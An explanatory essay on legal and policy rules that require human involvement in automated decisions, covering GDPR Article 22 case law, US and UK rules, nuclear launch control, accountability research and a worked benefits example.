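Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to a general rule that a human must decide. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

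A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but would not say how it weighted the data. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* points out that a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan.

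The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

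The ruling makes a model's influence part of the legal test but gives no percentage at which that influence becomes determining. A bank could measure the influence by having staff assess some applications before they see the score. If staff nearly always change their assessments to match the score, their involvement is unlikely to have much effect on the results or carry much weight in court.

Regulators have begun to enforce the ruling. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without their consent where others would use the score for an automated decision, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

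Courts have also strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the agency that ran the check would not explain its logic. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the Court of Justice ruled she was entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to process her data. In October 2026, Germany's top civil court ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could not rely on a blanket claim of trade secrecy and must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). An AI could help write the explanations these rulings require, and neither ruling requires a person to have made the decision.

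The largest recent penalty was for decisions made without human involvement. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

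Governments can also widen the exceptions. A German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Six days later, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) set out the position of Germany's data protection authorities that the law creates a further exception to the ban, but companies still need a separate legal basis for processing the data. The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the British version of Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

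The EU is considering a smaller change. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi found in March that the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would still clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Council agreed its position on 21 October, and Parliament should agree its own in February. Article 22 stays as it is until both agree on a final text.

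### What judges may use AI for

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, says AI may help with summarising documents and administrative work. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

The guidance warns against using chatbots for legal analysis partly because public chatbots did not reason convincingly, and better models could make that advice out of date. The guidance also rests on a judge's personal responsibility, which does not depend on how well a chatbot reasons.

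Interim guidance for US federal courts from July 2025 likewise cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A judge could still read an AI's draft ruling before deciding and be persuaded by it.

Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in 2025 and later told a senator that their staff had used AI to help draft them. The judges had to answer for the orders because they held the office, even though neither had typed the prompts. This is some evidence that personal responsibility works, though only after lawyers in the cases had spotted the mistakes.

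### The US rules for "high-impact" AI

The US government's rules for its own agencies do not reserve decisions for people. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services.

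An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Senior AI officials can waive these requirements in writing for a particular use.

"Principal basis" resembles the Court of Justice's "determining role", since both concern how much weight the AI's output carries rather than who signs the decision. The memorandum states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a signature. But an agency that follows the rules can let the AI make the decision, which Article 22 would allow only under an exception.

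### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, the UK and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. A US law passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

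A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack still controls the decision, but the warning may be almost the only evidence available. The US–Chinese statement would allow this. The 2022 commitment also covers "informing" the decision, so it would require people to be involved in producing the warning. Neither statement is a treaty, Russia is not a party to either, and outsiders would struggle to verify what software a country uses in its command centres.

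In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. His judgement is a good argument for having a person in the loop, though a different officer might have believed the system, and a better system might not have raised the alarm.

Better AI is unlikely to remove the reason for keeping nuclear launch decisions with people, because nobody can test the AI properly. There is no record of thousands of real nuclear attacks on which to measure its performance, and simulated attacks depend on guesses about how an enemy would behave. A mistaken launch also cannot be undone, whereas a leader who waits by mistake can still launch later, perhaps with fewer missiles. Letting an AI cast doubt on a warning is therefore much easier to justify than letting it launch a missile.

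### Control and blame

All these rules give a person some role, but that person may have very little power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much the person can affect the result. It uses an idea from the theory of computation called an "oracle machine", a program that can pause to query an outside source, which in this case is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results.

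| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example: planning a route | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the system continue or stop it | Accept or reject one route | Inattention, or not daring to stop it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | Choose one of several routes | Misunderstanding the options, with no later check |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions along the way | Discuss timing, stops and the type of route | Fatigue, unclear roles, or many questions that change little |

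Under trivial monitoring, a system computes a function that does not depend on the person, who can only stop it from giving an answer. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, and involved interaction to a Turing reduction. These mathematical categories do not determine how useful the person is. Twenty yes-or-no questions can produce the same results as one choice from 1,048,576 options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

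Chiodo and colleagues apply the classification to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

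Uber settled with the victim's family, but only the employee faced criminal charges, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and the warning came too late to help. Chiodo and colleagues call a person who takes the blame for a system in this way a "moral crumple zone".

They recommend more involved interaction, which gives people more influence and makes the reasoning easier to follow. They argue that this also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, and they call the trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong, since investigators could rerun a recorded case with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. Courts also assign responsibility for decisions that surgical teams share.

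Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which several employers had exposed the same worker to asbestos as a possible model for shared blame. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma, the cancer in question, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one employer. Someone harmed by an AI might also prefer to claim the full amount from the company and leave it to recover a share from others.

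### Judging oversight by the law of negligence

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes asking whether the organisation took reasonable care, instead of whether a person was present. The proposal uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution although:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm, and L the size of the loss. This is close to the test for whether a human check is worthwhile, except that L includes losses to other people. A company that ignores what its mistakes cost customers can therefore judge a check too expensive when a court would not.

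Htin would require the organisation using the AI to design a real role for the person. For example, judges might have to record their reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff would practise with an AI that was failing. Developers would have to show that their systems were robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developers and the organisations using their systems would both have to monitor them and report failures.

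This would move much of the blame away from people such as social workers. Htin points out that they can be criticised for overriding an algorithm if a child then dies, and for following it if it turns out to discriminate. It could also reward paperwork, because a developer might follow every step of a standard and still sell a dangerous product. Negligence law usually compensates people after they have been harmed, and it does not give a defendant the right to a human judge or determine who may launch a missile.

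### Stopping a welfare benefit

Suppose a benefits office reviews 10,000 claims a month, and the claimant still qualifies in 9,000 of them. Caseworkers wrongly stop 3% of these valid claims and miss 10% of the 1,000 invalid ones. An AI wrongly stops 1% and misses 5%.

The office could also let the AI propose which payments to stop and have an officer hear each claimant before deciding. Suppose the officer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong proposals to stop a payment, often because the claimant explains something missing from the file, such as a hospital stay, but wrongly continues 2% of the payments that should stop. A hearing takes 45 minutes and costs £15, and each error costs the claimant or the public £600.

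| Arrangement | Payments wrongly stopped | Payments wrongly continued | Monthly cost of errors and hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide | 270 | 100 | £222,000 |
| AI decides | 90 | 50 | £84,000 |
| AI proposes, officer signs | 90 | 50 | £84,000, plus the officer's time |
| AI proposes, officer hears the claimant | 36 | 69 | £78,600 |

Under a rule based on performance, the office should take the decision away from caseworkers working alone, because they wrongly cut off 180 more people a month than the AI. It should keep the hearings because they save slightly more than they cost, but drop the signature because it wastes money. The Learned Hand formula leads to the same conclusion, since the office could prevent a larger loss at a smaller cost.

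Suppose a new AI wrongly stops only 9 payments a month and still misses 50 that should be stopped. Hearings would correct the decision for about five people but wrongly continue 19 payments. They would raise total monthly costs from £35,400 to about £58,000, so a rule based on performance would require abolishing the hearings.

A rule based on accountability would keep some tasks with people. However well AI performs, people losing their income would be owed reasons and a chance to persuade someone with the power to keep paying them. An officer's signature would not be enough if she had not looked at the case, because she could not give her own reasons for the decision. The rule gives much less reason to stop AI from renewing a payment by itself, as long as a senior official answers for any public money this wastes.

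Hearing everyone for the sake of accountability would, in this example, cause about 14 more errors a month than leaving the decision to the new AI. The office could reduce the number of extra errors by writing to claimants to explain why it plans to stop their payments, and offering anyone who asks a hearing before the money stops. If 150 people asked, the hearings would cost £2,250. Some of those who most need a hearing might not ask, so the office would have to phone people it knows to be ill or unable to read the letter.

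The legal requirements would depend on where the decision was made. In the EU, the office would normally need a national law with safeguards before it could let the AI stop payments alone. In the UK, the 1998 Act already provides this authority for many benefits, subject to the data protection safeguards. A US federal agency would have to treat the AI as high-impact even if an officer held every hearing, but the memorandum does not bind state governments, which run many benefit programmes.

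Whichever law applies, the officer needs enough time to hear people. With the first AI, 1,040 hearings of 45 minutes take 780 hours a month. If the office hires one officer for 140 hours instead, each claimant gets about eight minutes. She will probably sign what the AI proposes, and she will get the blame when it is wrong.
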